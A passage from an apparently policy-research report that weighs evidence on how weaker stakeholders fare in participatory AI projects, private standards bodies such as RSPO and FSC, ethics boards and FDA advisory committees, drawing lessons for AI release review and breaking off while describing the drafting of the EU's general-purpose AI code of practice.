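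Delgado and colleagues don't give a single figure for how many projects shared decision power, but several of their counts come close:

| Feature of the project | Number out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants could shape the user interface | 80 |
| The project sought to involve participants in shaping the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants could give input on the model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
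| The team met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Community members took part throughout the project | 3 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |

The two figures of eight projects, or 10%, come closest to measuring how many projects gave participants power over important decisions. They may overstate that number, since people who give input on a model don't necessarily decide anything. In 74 of the 80 projects, the project's leaders identified and chose the participants.

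The researchers also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. Many had wanted to share more power but lacked time and money, or had to meet targets set by managers. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of participation, but thought this was still better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because token participation can replace more meaningful participation.

Like MSI Integrity, they found that proxies often stood in for affected people. Educators played the part of children in one project, and actors played patients in another. Some teams had participants train a model of their preferences, then used it to vote on their behalf. User research specialists often acted as intermediaries between participants and engineers, so much so that one interviewee on the AI side hardly got to speak to the participants.

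The review covers research projects in fields such as education and health care, and it relies on the papers' authors to describe their own methods. It provides little direct evidence about bodies that review frontier models. It probably also overstates how much AI developers in general involve the public, because it includes only projects that set out to do so. *To be truly participative* adds that communities usually take part in early design and lose influence once a system is running. Release review happens near the end of development, when, by this account, participation is weakest.

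### What the counts leave out

A count of seats doesn't show who chairs meetings, who writes drafts or whether a minority can block a decision. Some initiatives, for example, require two-thirds of each stakeholder group to support a proposal, so a group with three seats can have as much power as one with twelve. MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center acknowledge this and also warn that equal numbers don't guarantee equal participation.

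Counting comments is misleading in a different way, because groups can influence a rule before there is a draft to comment on. Suppose a rule's strictness runs from 0 to 100, and companies always want it lower. In one case, an agency wants 50 but proposes 70 so it can appear to compromise. In the other, the agency wants 80, but companies privately talk it down to 50 before it publishes a draft.

| Case | Agency's original aim | Published proposal | Final rule | Apparent business influence | Actual business influence |
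|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency leaves room to compromise | 50 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Companies lobby before publication | 80 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 30 |

A researcher who compares proposals with final rules would wrongly find business influence in the first case and miss it in the second. Meeting logs like the ones Krawiec used help with the second problem but not the first, because only the agency knows what it originally wanted.

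Researchers may also not know what weak parties wanted. A union that asks for a strictness of 60 and gets it may have wanted 90 but thought nothing above 60 was realistic. If the union never commented, researchers have no request to compare with the result, so they can't tell whether a final rule of 60 was a disaster for its members or exactly what they would have chosen. Studies of comments leave out groups that never commented, so a finding that poor groups do as well as rich ones would apply only to the poor groups that took part.

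Asking affected people directly is the obvious remedy, but their answers may change as they learn more. In one of the AI projects that Delgado and colleagues studied, participants helped design a system for allocating resources, and many ended with very different priorities from those they started with. For example, someone might at first care only about getting resources nearby, then start to wonder while comparing cases whether poverty and income should count too. A researcher's measure of the project's fairness would therefore depend on whether it used participants' first answers or their last. Recording both would at least show whether a decision went against what people wanted before the discussion, after it, or at both points.

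## Case studies of long-running private standards bodies

Some private standards bodies have decades of minutes, complaints and resignation letters. Researchers can use these records to follow villagers or internet users from the first invitation to the finished rule, and then check whether companies obeyed it. The records can also show the order in which a weak party loses influence, which counts of seats and comments can't. Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism* (2019) separates "ancillary" bodies, which feed into the work of intergovernmental agencies, from "executive" ones, which do the governing themselves. Certification schemes for palm oil and timber are executive because companies can apply their standards without a government adopting them first.

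### Palm oil, from invitation to audit

Plantation companies, manufacturers and campaign groups founded the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) in 2004, when critics were blaming the industry for clearing rainforest and taking people's land. Companies that pass an audit against its standard can sell their oil as certified. Two groups have a lot at stake but little money: smallholders, who grow oil palm on small plots, and villagers, who often live where companies want to plant, on customary land held by tradition without written title.

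Many of these people never attend a meeting. The RSPO study *Intermediary outreach and engagement in producing countries*, published on the roundtable's website, concludes that poorer people with small institutions can rarely take part continuously. It lists barriers including language, lack of money, limited schooling and not knowing about the roundtable, and adds that some people may not be involved yet. A village has little reason to pay attention to a palm oil standard until a company wants its land, and by then others have written the standard. Workers, women and indigenous peoples mostly attended only occasionally, when another member or a campaign group sponsored them, which probably gave the sponsor some say in who came.

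Those who did attend found that the format suited some complaints better than others. Villagers and family farmers described pollution, lost land, debts and the criminalisation of their protests. Smallholders objected to their dependence on the companies they farmed for, unstable prices and the emphasis on high yields. But the members were negotiating criteria that an auditor could check. A villager's account of how a company took her family's land might become, at most, a requirement that companies have a procedure for land claims, which a company can meet without returning any land.

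Villagers could also pursue a grievance as a dispute with one company. They saw some value in this, but they and the smallholders wanted to discuss justice in the plenary session, where members were defining the rules. A village whose complaint is moved out of the plenary may get a good settlement with one company, but it loses its influence over the rules that bind every member. This is close to what Young calls internal exclusion. The evidence comes from field observation, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

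The message of the roundtable's 2010 conference was that the organisation was "for smallholders too", and Norsianus, the advocacy coordinator of an independent union of oil palm farmers, spoke from the main stage. Rainforest Action Network, a campaign group, wrote that what its representative saw there cast significant doubt on the message. At the 2025 conference, smallholder associations were still asking for fairer policies and inclusion in the standard, according to Eco-Business' *Palm smallholders of Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand demand recognition as partners* (2025). RSPO's (2025) statement from the same conference called for wider use of existing technological and scientific tools. Smallholders have had a voice at these conferences for at least fifteen years, but their demands suggest that it has brought them limited influence.

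Environmental and social organisations together hold four of the 16 seats on the roundtable's board. Marcus Colchester of the Forest Peoples Programme, a human rights organisation, held one for six years. In *Twenty years of engagement with the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil*, he writes that even when all the campaigners agree, they are in a minority and have to persuade the companies. They sometimes succeeded, and he credits his organisation with a central part in adding to the standard protections for customary land and human rights defenders, and a requirement for communities' free, prior and informed consent.

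These additions count against the theory that weak parties can remove clauses under consensus but rarely add them. Colchester is describing his own organisation's achievements, so he may overstate its part. But the companies probably needed the campaigners' endorsement, because a label for responsible palm oil is worth less if every human rights group condemns it. That would have given the campaigners bargaining power. Grants paid for all of their work, which fits Olson's exception for philanthropy.

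Much of what the campaigners won in the written standard was not upheld in practice. Colchester reports that companies caught breaking the standard often avoid their obligations by giving up their membership or selling the estates involved.

A stricter standard can also put two weak groups at odds, because villagers gain from extra safeguards while smallholders struggle to pay for the audits. According to Eco-Business' *Palm oil watchdog adds new targets*, smallholders account for about 40% of the plantation area in Indonesia and Malaysia. But only about 170,000 (roughly 2.4%) of the world's more than 7 million small growers have RSPO certification.

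Colchester's organisation stays in the roundtable because the communities it supports ask it to and have few other ways of being heard. Its continued participation is therefore weak evidence that the roundtable serves those communities well, since their alternatives may just be worse.

### Equal votes in forestry

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) gives its campaigners much more formal power. It began in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a forest convention at the Rio Earth Summit. FSC's *Governance* describes an organisation of more than 1,000 members, divided into environmental, social and economic chambers. Each chamber has a third of the votes, regardless of its size, and splits them equally between members from the global North (broadly, the richer countries) and the South.

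Suppose the social chamber has 50 members and the economic chamber has 400. If members within a chamber count equally, each social member has 33.3% ÷ 50, or 0.67%, of the total vote. Each economic member has 33.3% ÷ 400, or 0.083%, so a social member's vote counts eight times as much.

The North-South split can widen the difference. If four-fifths of the members in both chambers come from the North, the votes look like this:

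| Type of member | Number of members | Share of the total vote for each |
|---|---|---|
| Southern social | 10 | 1.67% |
| Northern social | 40 | 0.42% |
| Southern economic | 80 | 0.21% |
| Northern economic | 320 | 0.05% |

One southern social member now has as much weight as 32 northern economic members. (The real system is slightly more complicated, because organisations count for more than individuals.)

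This weighting stops businesses from winning by recruiting more businesses, but it doesn't let the other chambers impose a rule on them. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* explains that, in theory, a motion passes only after consensus among the three chambers. Any one chamber can therefore block a motion that the other two support, even if all 400 companies want it.

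Earthsight, an investigative nonprofit, reports that industry blocked key reforms at the 2022 assembly in Bali. Earthsight is not neutral, since it had published an open letter demanding urgent reform the year before. But the outcome it describes is to be expected when decisions require consensus and one chamber prefers the existing rules.

Companies also have leverage outside the assembly, because the FSC risks losing them to rival labels if it tightens its rules. Many of these labels originally required timber producers to measure and record their practices but set no minimum standards for the forest itself. Some later joined an umbrella scheme, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification.

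Enforcement is another weak point, and a village's vote on a standard does little good if nobody has time to check whether nearby companies comply. Timber companies pay the private firms that audit them, and an FSC subsidiary supervises the auditors. In 2008 this subsidiary had three programme managers for 8,000 certificates, and critics said it couldn't properly investigate its backlog of complaints. By 2011 it still had three managers, but the number of certificates had passed 22,000.

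Some campaigners gave up on the FSC. FERN, a European forest group, joined Greenpeace and several businesses in 2008 to demand changes, and withdrew in 2011. Departures like this don't change the balance of votes between chambers, even if most campaigners leave. If ten of the 50 social members resign, the social chamber still has a third of the votes, and each remaining member's share rises from 0.67% to 0.83%.

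The FSC got businesses and campaigners to agree on forestry standards where governments had failed, but it has neither transformed commercial forestry nor stopped tropical deforestation. Those are demanding goals for a voluntary label. *Is forest certification a hegemonic force* uses a fairer test, comparing the FSC with its producer-backed rivals. It concludes that the FSC works within the market economy but, compared with these rivals, challenges industry's dominance. Equal votes may well have contributed to this, although the FSC also differs from its rivals in who founded it.

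Votes at a global assembly may also have little bearing on a local conflict. Multi-stakeholder initiatives such as the FSC use stakeholder engagement to resolve disagreements, but *The Role of Multistakeholder Initiatives in the Radicalization of Resistance* (Maher, Pedemonte-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) links the FSC to a hardening of resistance in the conflict between the Mapuche, an indigenous people, and Chile's forestry industry. The FSC now has a permanent committee of indigenous peoples, which may help with its general policies. But the committee can't return disputed land, and people who want land may see little point in another consultation.

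### Secrets in the Global Network Initiative

An outside assessor for the Global Network Initiative (GNI) examines how each member company has handled government demands for censorship or personal data. The board, which sees much more than the public does, then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort. Some GNI members couldn't see the evidence, a problem that no voting system could fix.

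Members of the Global Network Initiative keep their discussions confidential. Human rights experts are supposed to explain the dangers that vulnerable groups face, and companies are supposed to be frank about how far they can protect users, according to a letter quoted in Help Net Security's *EFF leaves the Global Network Initiative*. Confidentiality makes sense because a company might never publicly admit a weakness that a hostile government could exploit. But it also means outsiders have to trust the members who took part.

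The letter came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had helped negotiate the initiative's creation and had belonged to it since 2008. EFF resigned in October 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks that year revealed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Its press release said it had lost confidence that the companies could speak freely about their own privacy and security systems (EFF, 2013). EFF said it could no longer put its name to joint statements while the government was preventing the companies from sharing crucial information. It also doubted that even independent audits would uncover weaknesses that secret government operations had created.

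In January 2014 the Global Network Initiative published the results of its first full assessments and found Google, Microsoft and Yahoo compliant. US secrecy law had kept the assessors from examining how the companies responded to national security orders, so the finding didn't cover the subject that most worried the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). EFF had a say in the organization and didn't accuse the companies of bad faith, but its membership lent its reputation to conclusions it couldn't check. Campaigners on an AI review board would be in the same position if the government classified a model's test results.

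A second critic left in 2016. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016) says that the centre had spent a year urging the initiative to become stronger and more viable. The centre announced its departure in the same week that seven telecommunications companies joined as observers. Two departures don't prove that the GNI failed, and other human rights groups remained. But when critical members leave, the rest can reach consensus more easily, and outsiders can infer less from their agreement.

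### Open participation at ICANN

Almost anyone can join many of the working groups at ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, and comment on its proposals without paying a fee. Contributing effectively means following technical discussions for months or years, mostly in English, and attending some of ICANN's international meetings helps. ICANN pays for some newcomers to travel, but they still need time off work.

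In 2000 ICANN let internet users elect five of its directors, and about 34,000 people voted. There were reasonable objections to the elections, since 34,000 volunteers couldn't represent every internet user and a company or government could easily enrol its supporters. ICANN then abandoned the elections, and users now work through an advisory committee and regional organisations, which together choose only one of the board's 16 voting directors.

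A dispute over the .org domain, which many charities use, shows that inviting public comment can have little effect on a decision. In 2019 ICANN proposed removing the limits on .org prices. It received more than 3,000 comments, nearly all of them opposed, and removed the limits anyway. Later that year, the Internet Society, a nonprofit that controlled the .org registry, agreed to sell it to an investment firm. Charities protested again, and California's Attorney General, who supervises nonprofits in the state, including ICANN, urged ICANN to reject the sale. ICANN blocked it in April 2020. The two decisions raised different questions, so they aren't fully comparable, but the charities won only when an official with legal authority over ICANN supported them.

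ICANN was also involved in a dispute about who could create a new body. In April 2014 Brazil hosted NETmundial, an open conference on how to govern the internet. ICANN, the World Economic Forum and Brazil's Internet Steering Committee then launched a follow-up, the NETmundial Initiative. They proposed a 25-member council with five permanent seats, three of them for themselves. Critics compared this to the UN Security Council, and in November the Internet Society declined to take part, objecting that the founders had not built the initiative openly and from the bottom up.

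The three founders had only three of the council's 25 votes, so they couldn't have passed anything alone. But a permanent member keeps its seat whatever it does, while other members may have to please whoever decides on their reappointment. The founders also set the council's purpose before most members arrived. The Internet Society could refuse the invitation and still have influence elsewhere, including over technical standards. A small users' group that refused would probably have gone unnoticed.

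### Agreements that workers can enforce

In palm oil and forestry, a company that dislikes a rule can often leave at modest cost. Two labour agreements made leaving expensive by binding the companies' customers. The first is the Fair Food Program, which has covered most of Florida's tomato industry since 2011. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a Florida farmworkers' organisation, created it after years of boycotts against fast-food chains. Buyers including McDonald's and Walmart have signed legally binding agreements to pay a small premium for workers and to stop buying from any grower the programme suspends. Workers helped write the code of conduct, learn about it from other workers during paid hours, and can call a complaints line at any time. A separate monitoring organisation investigates complaints and audits farms.

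To see why growers comply, suppose a grower must spend $200,000 a year to provide shade, record working hours accurately and dismiss abusive supervisors. It will comply if suspension would cost it $1 million in profit from participating buyers. A palm oil company facing a $200,000 bill has less reason to pay, and may resign instead, if its certified sales bring in only $50,000 more than uncertified ones would.

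Buyers have paid tens of millions of dollars in premiums. The programme also reports that growers have dismissed supervisors for sexual harassment and that forced labour, which US prosecutors had repeatedly found in Florida's fields, has become very rare on participating farms. Most of these figures come from the programme itself, but it has good access to information because workers can complain without going through their employer, and it can suspend a grower without the grower's consent.

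The second agreement followed the April 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza, a garment factory building in Bangladesh. The collapse killed more than 1,100 people. Global unions and clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh the next month, and more than 200 brands eventually joined. Unions and brands had equal numbers on its steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Independent engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories and published their findings. Brands had to help make repairs affordable and to stop ordering from suppliers that refused to carry them out.

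Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and in 2016 they brought two cases in The Hague. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, mostly for factory repairs. By the end of the Accord's first phase in 2018, factories had fixed about 90% of the hazards the engineers first identified.

Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American companies created the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in 2013. Unions had no equal share in governing the Alliance and couldn't enforce its terms as they could the Accord's, yet it reported a similar repair rate in its smaller group of factories. The two schemes weren't independent, since some factories belonged to both and the Accord's public reports may have put pressure on the Alliance. Even so, the repair figures alone can't show that union power made factories safer. The arbitration cases are better evidence of union influence, because the unions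 obtained money that the brands had not otherwise agreed to pay.

Both agreements relied on a few large buyers with famous brands, and on campaigners who could embarrass them. Buyers under less pressure can decline to join, as the burger chain Wendy's did with the Fair Food Program. The affected parties, tomato pickers and garment workers, were also easy to identify and had organisations that could negotiate for them. Palm oil is a harder case, because manufacturers mix it into thousands of products and many importers don't ask for certification.

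### How researchers choose cases

Researchers tend to study bodies that people are already arguing about. Suppose 20 of 100 standards bodies badly fail their weaker members. If researchers study half of these failures but only a tenth of the other 80, they will write about ten failures and eight others. Failures would then make up 56% of the published cases but only 20% of the bodies. The records have a similar bias, because members who resign in protest often publish their reasons, while contented members rarely explain why they stayed.

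This bias matters less for evidence about mechanisms. If a company escapes a complaint by leaving the palm oil roundtable, the example shows that this can happen, regardless of why researchers chose to study palm oil. It is harder to tell which of a case's many features mattered, but comparing the same case over time can help.

Researchers also choose cases because they succeeded, but an earlier attempt at the Accord had failed. Before the Rana Plaza collapse, unions and labour groups drafted a binding safety agreement for Bangladesh that would take effect once four brands signed, but they had persuaded only two by the end of 2012.

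## Evidence from boards that review medicines and human research

A drug company needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug, whereas a palm oil company that dislikes the roundtable's rules can leave and go on selling. Likewise, a researcher at an American medical centre generally needs a research ethics board's approval before starting a study on people. Both kinds of review resemble release review for frontier AI, in that someone with private data and a reason to hurry submits technical evidence, and the reviewers allow, delay or refuse the project. Both also reserve seats for people who aren't scientists.

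### Who has to be on the board

A hospital or university usually appoints its own ethics board, which Americans call an institutional review board. The researcher submits a study plan, called a protocol, and the consent form that participants will sign. The board can approve the study, ask for changes or reject it, and the hospital's management can't overrule a rejection.

An institutional review board needs only five members, though many have 15 or more. US federal rules, quoted in Klitzman's *Institutional Review Board Community Members* (2012), require "at least one member whose primary concerns are in nonscientific areas" and at least one who has no affiliation with the institution and no close relative there. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, decided that one person could fill both roles. The rules also require a non-scientist to be present when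 the full board votes, but approval takes only a majority, so the other members can outvote that person.

These definitions state what a member must not be, and some boards have filled the seats with people who have ties to research. Columbia University (2026) lists a member of its ethics board's administrative staff as a non-scientist alternate. In Butcher (2020), *Community Member's Perspective*, a board's community member describes his career of more than 50 years as a research scientist. One of Klitzman's interviewees served as a community member while managing the office of a research company whose studies the board reviewed. Each may be a good reviewer, but none obviously represents the people on whom researchers test drugs. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) reports that no formal rule requires a board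 to include anyone who has taken part in a study.

The FDA's drug advisory committees consist mostly of outside medical experts, who question the company and the agency's staff in public and then vote. By law, each committee also includes a consumer representative. Since 1991, the FDA has also appointed patient representatives who have the disease in question or care for someone who does. Consumer and patient representatives normally vote. The industry representative joins the discussion but has no vote.

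Two lay votes rarely decide a committee's vote. The median committee in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* had 15 voting members. On a committee of that size, two lay members who vote together change the majority only when the other 13 members split seven to six. They may still affect the result by persuading the experts before the vote.

### What lay members of ethics boards say

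The chair or staff of an ethics board typically assign each application to a few primary reviewers, who read it closely and lead the discussion. Candilis, Lidz and colleagues studied meetings at eight leading medical centres and found that the primary reviewers and chairs contributed a lot, while the other members said little. Whoever assigns the applications therefore strongly influences who speaks.

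Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012), in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, recorded 17 meetings that community members attended. These members were seldom primary reviewers and told interviewers they hesitated to take on the role. As secondary reviewers, they participated less than other members in that role. They played a markedly greater role in discussing applications they were not assigned to review, where they concentrated on what the consent form disclosed. A likely explanation is that an assigned reviewer has to assess the whole study, including its statistics, whereas an unassigned member can choose the subjects she understands.

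Lay members give mixed accounts of their experience. Sengupta and Lo interviewed 32 of them, from 11 boards, in 2000. According to Relias Media's *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect*, 94% described positive experiences with the scientists on their boards, but 88% had occasionally experienced disrespect or intimidation. Only seven of the 32 had received a formal orientation. One man, who knew something about the drug under review, asked whether two patients had suffered side effects because they hadn't taken it as directed. The others looked at him as if he "just landed from Krypton" and carried on. If his account is accurate, being labelled a "non-scientist" kept him from being heard on a point he was competent to raise, much as Fraser and Young would expect.

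Sengupta and Lo's results may be too favourable, because they interviewed only people who had served for more than six months. Their interviewees had served for over eight years on average. Klitzman suspects that many unaffiliated members leave much sooner because they feel unprepared or overwhelmed.

At some institutions, lay members can apparently have a voice on a technical board, at least by their own account. Allison, Abbott and Wichman (2008), in *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, surveyed 28 non-scientists on the NIH's own boards. According to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*, these members reported that they contributed actively and that others listened to them. Nearly three-quarters of those who replied saw reviewing the consent form as their main duty.

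### Do they change decisions?

Klitzman interviewed 46 people, mostly chairs and administrators, and found that boards vary widely in how they use their lay members. Some ask them to read only the consent form, and others make them primary reviewers of whole studies. One chair gave extra weight to community members' opinions and said that the board would postpone a study if its consent form wasn't clear. This is fairly direct evidence of lay members' influence, although it comes from a chair describing their own board.

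An early survey by Gray and colleagues, summarised in a National Academies volume, makes it more plausible that lay members have such influence. Boards changed or queried half of the projects they reviewed, and the largest share of the changes concerned consent forms and procedures, the part of an application that lay members concentrate on.

But a clearer consent form only helps people decide whether to join a study. It doesn't reduce the dose or improve a poor design. Tumilty and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found that lay members rely heavily on the scientists for those questions. A consumer representative on an AI board could similarly end up improving the public description of a model's risks while the engineers decide how long to test it.

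None of these studies compares the decisions of similar boards with and without lay members. Researchers could do this by sending the same mock application to both kinds of board. They could also test the effect of giving every member a veto, since a quarter of the boards in the early survey required unanimity and two-thirds accepted a majority. Only seven of the 198 papers in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* studied research participants, so it is hard to say whether boards decide as participants would wish.

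Lay members don't necessarily know what participants want either. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members offered a non-scientific view of the study more than they represented a community. One board in Klitzman's interviews relied on an American Indian adviser who turned out to know little about the culture concerned. On another, ministers who were supposed to check the researchers' work praised the hospital's studies from the pulpit and helped to recruit participants.

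One remedy is to add lay seats. According to the National Academies' *Increasing the Role of the Public in Research Oversight*, two national advisory bodies recommended in the early 2000s that at least a quarter of each board's members come from outside science or the institution, or represent participants. Another remedy is to choose lay members for what they know. Tumilty and colleagues describe a study in which non-scientists on ethics boards thought they lacked expertise, while members of community advisory boards considered themselves experts on their communities. The University of Utah has gone further by setting up an ethics panel made up entirely of unaffiliated non-scientists, which CARE-Q (2025) presents as a source of expertise for researchers.

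### How often the FDA follows its committees

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The agency doesn't have to follow a committee's advice, but its actions matched 262 of the 298 votes that the researchers could compare, or 88%. For new drugs, the results were as follows:

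| Committee's vote | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 | Median wait, if approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) | 74 days |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | 700 days |

(The later count leaves out eight votes that a committee replaced by voting again.)

Committees and the FDA both favour most drugs, so they would often agree by chance. In the later count, committees supported 71% of drugs and the FDA approved 78%. If the two had decided independently, they would have agreed about 62% of the time (0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.22). They actually agreed 88% of the time on new drugs, so a committee's vote clearly helps predict the FDA's decision.

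Daval and colleagues point out, however, that the advisers may persuade the FDA or may simply predict a decision it was going to make anyway. The FDA might also organise a committee to favour the result it wants. It could do this through temporary members, who made up half of the voters at the meetings from 2017 to 2021. The majority vote among temporary members matched the FDA's action 87.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% among permanent members, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

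The FDA also decides whether to convene a committee at all. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. When it approved a drug after a negative vote, it usually hadn't reconvened the committee, even if new evidence had appeared since the vote. A patient representative's seat gives them no influence over a decision if the committee doesn't meet. A rule that certain AI models must always go to the review committee might therefore help its weaker members more than an extra seat would.

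### Members with ties to the company

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, studied more than 15,000 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no financial ties, members with ties only to the drug's maker, known as its sponsor, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in the sponsor's favour. Members who sat on an advisory board only for the sponsor had about five times the odds.

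Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a member without ties has a 50% chance of supporting the sponsor, multiplying the odds by 1.49 raises the chance to 60%, and multiplying them by five raises it to 83%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors were not significantly more favourable than members with no ties.

These figures don't prove that money changed anyone's vote, because companies may hire experts who already like their products. But ties to several competitors didn't have the same association, which is reassuring. By analogy, a safety tester that depends on one AI developer would worry us more than one with several competing clients. The second tester might still favour whatever all its clients want, such as a shorter testing period.

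Patient and consumer representatives seldom take drug company money personally, but their organisations often do. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received drug company money that year. At 10.7%, the group had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review.

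These are probably underestimates, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed a group had no such donors if they couldn't find any. Representatives often didn't mention their ties at the meeting. The FDA can also let a member with an apparent conflict take part, and it has never published the waivers it grants for this purpose.

Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether these representatives voted differently. A group for people with a rare disease may take company money because nobody else offers any, and its members may want a risky drug approved regardless of who funds the group. But an outsider can't tell a patient's honest wish for a drug from a view that the company's money has encouraged.

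An FDA committee voted against flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women, in 2010. Another voted for it in 2015, after a campaign called Even the Score, partly funded by the drug's maker, had accused the FDA of neglecting women's sexual health. The company had also submitted new data by then, so the campaign may not have decided the outcome. But some of the women the committee heard from were part of that campaign, while women who doubted the drug had no comparable funding.

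Olson's theory predicts this imbalance, and companies can make it worse by paying for advocates whose aims suit them. For example, an AI developer could fund a disability group that wants quick access to a new AI assistant. A body can require its members to disclose who funds their organisations, or it can fund lay members itself through a levy on all developers.

### How AIDS activists got in

In the 1980s the US government ran trials of possible AIDS drugs while thousands of people were dying without an effective treatment. Many trials gave some participants a placebo and barred everyone from taking other medicines. Some participants had their pills analysed to find out whether they were getting the drug, or shared pills so that everyone got some of the drug. Both practices made the results harder to interpret.

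Activists in New York founded ACT UP, the best-known AIDS protest group, in 1987. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters. After another large protest, at the NIH in 1990, activists gained seats on the committees of the government's AIDS trials network. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995), the sociologist Steven Epstein argues that the activists made themselves credible participants in research and changed how scientists carried it out.

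Researchers relaxed trial rules that had excluded people who took other medicines, and tried harder to recruit women and people of colour. Under a scheme called the parallel track, people who couldn't join a trial could receive a promising drug while the trial continued. These changes went well beyond what lay members of ethics boards usually achieve when they comment on consent forms.

The difference was partly due to organisation. Gay communities in New York and San Francisco already had newspapers, clinics and political groups, and many of their members were professionals who could raise money and talk to journalists. An activist on a trials committee had colleagues who read the documents with her and would protest if the committee ignored her. A community member whom an ethics board finds by word of mouth has no such support.

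Activists with no medical training also studied virology and trial statistics until they could argue with specialists in technical terms. They found that some statisticians already doubted whether such strict entry rules were necessary, since doctors would later give the drugs to ordinary patients who also took other medicines. By taking these statisticians' side in the dispute, the activists gained expert allies and a methodological argument to add to their moral one.

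Officials listened because protests embarrassed their agencies and because researchers needed patients' cooperation. A trial fails if too few people join it or if participants secretly take other drugs. Activists could credibly say that patients would follow the rules of a trial they considered fair, so scientists who wanted usable data had reason to negotiate. Talisse and Young disagreed about whether activists should deliberate or protest. In this case, activists got into the committees by protesting and were effective there because of their knowledge.

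*Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) also discusses problems that came with the activists' success. Those who learned the science became experts themselves, which made it harder for others in the movement to follow or challenge them. These experts were mostly white, educated gay men, and many women and people of colour with AIDS felt that the movement put their needs second. In 1992 some of the treatment specialists left ACT UP to form the Treatment Action Group. Two years later the group urged the FDA not to approve the drug saquinavir early, because it wanted a large trial first. Other activists wanted quick access, so a single "patient seat" could not have represented both positions. The FDA approved the drug in 1995.

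The activists' greatest successes also came when they asked for faster access to drugs, which usually suited the manufacturers. Their main opponents were officials and trial scientists, though they also fought manufacturers over prices. The reforms to trials are therefore weak evidence that an organised lay group can win a safety requirement that a company opposes. AI boards will often face that harder case, when a union or a patients' association wants a developer to delay a release.

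### What carries over to AI

Much of the evidence about lay members should apply to AI boards, where lay members would also sit among specialists and review technical files they didn't write. They would probably speak more about public warnings than about test design unless they had training and time. The findings on company ties should also apply, because AI developers can fund advocacy groups and employ experts as easily as drug companies can.

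It is less clear who the equivalent of patients would be for frontier AI. A drug's risks fall mainly on the people who take it, and research participants can refuse to take part. A hospital whose computers fail after an AI-assisted cyberattack never agreed to that risk, and its managers may not have used the model. Few affected parties have the power over a developer that AIDS patients had over drug trials, because the developer can usually finish its tests without them. Workers who label its data or test its models may be an exception.

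Evidence about a drug is also more settled than evidence about an AI model. A company usually tests a fixed product for a stated disease, and FDA staff review the trial data themselves before the committee meets. Daval and colleagues note that the public meetings can reveal results that would otherwise stay confidential. An AI model can do thousands of things, and people may discover new uses for it, including dangerous ones, after release. A board that sees only the developer's summary of its own tests knows less than a drug committee does.

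The FDA can legally refuse to approve a drug if the company won't supply the data, and the company can't sell the drug without approval. This gives the company a strong reason to answer even an unwelcome question from a consumer representative on an FDA advisory committee, though the committee itself only advises. No US agency has the same general legal power over new AI models.

That power would probably be stronger against an AI developer than against a drug company. When the FDA eventually approved a drug after a negative vote, the median wait was 700 days, but patents can keep a drug profitable for years afterwards. Developers replace their best models within months, so a model delayed that long would lose most of its value. Even a much shorter delay would be costly, so lay members would have real bargaining power, and developers would have a strong reason to oppose the law that gave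 them that power.

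## Records of bodies that write AI codes and standards

The European Commission's AI Office has some of the legal power over AI developers that US agencies lack. Under the EU's AI Act, it may require documents from developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and fine developers that mislead it. The Act leaves many details open, and lawmakers relied on two mixed bodies to fill them in. One wrote a code of practice for general-purpose models in 2024 and 2025. The other, a committee of Europe's standards organisations, is still writing technical standards for AI in sensitive settings such as schools and workplaces.

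The records of bodies that write AI codes and standards include membership lists, successive drafts and participants' testimony. The testimony may explain why a draft changed, but participants have reason to blame the procedure if they lost an argument, or to defend it if they ran it.

### How the EU drafted its code

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening online meeting on 30 September 2024. They included AI developers, companies that build on their models, civil society organisations, copyright holders and academics. The participants worked in four groups, chaired by independent experts whom the AI Office appointed. The experts, thirteen according to Euronews (2025), included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The European Audiovisual Observatory's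 *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the AI Office chose the chairs for their expertise, experience and independence, and also aimed for a mix of countries and genders.

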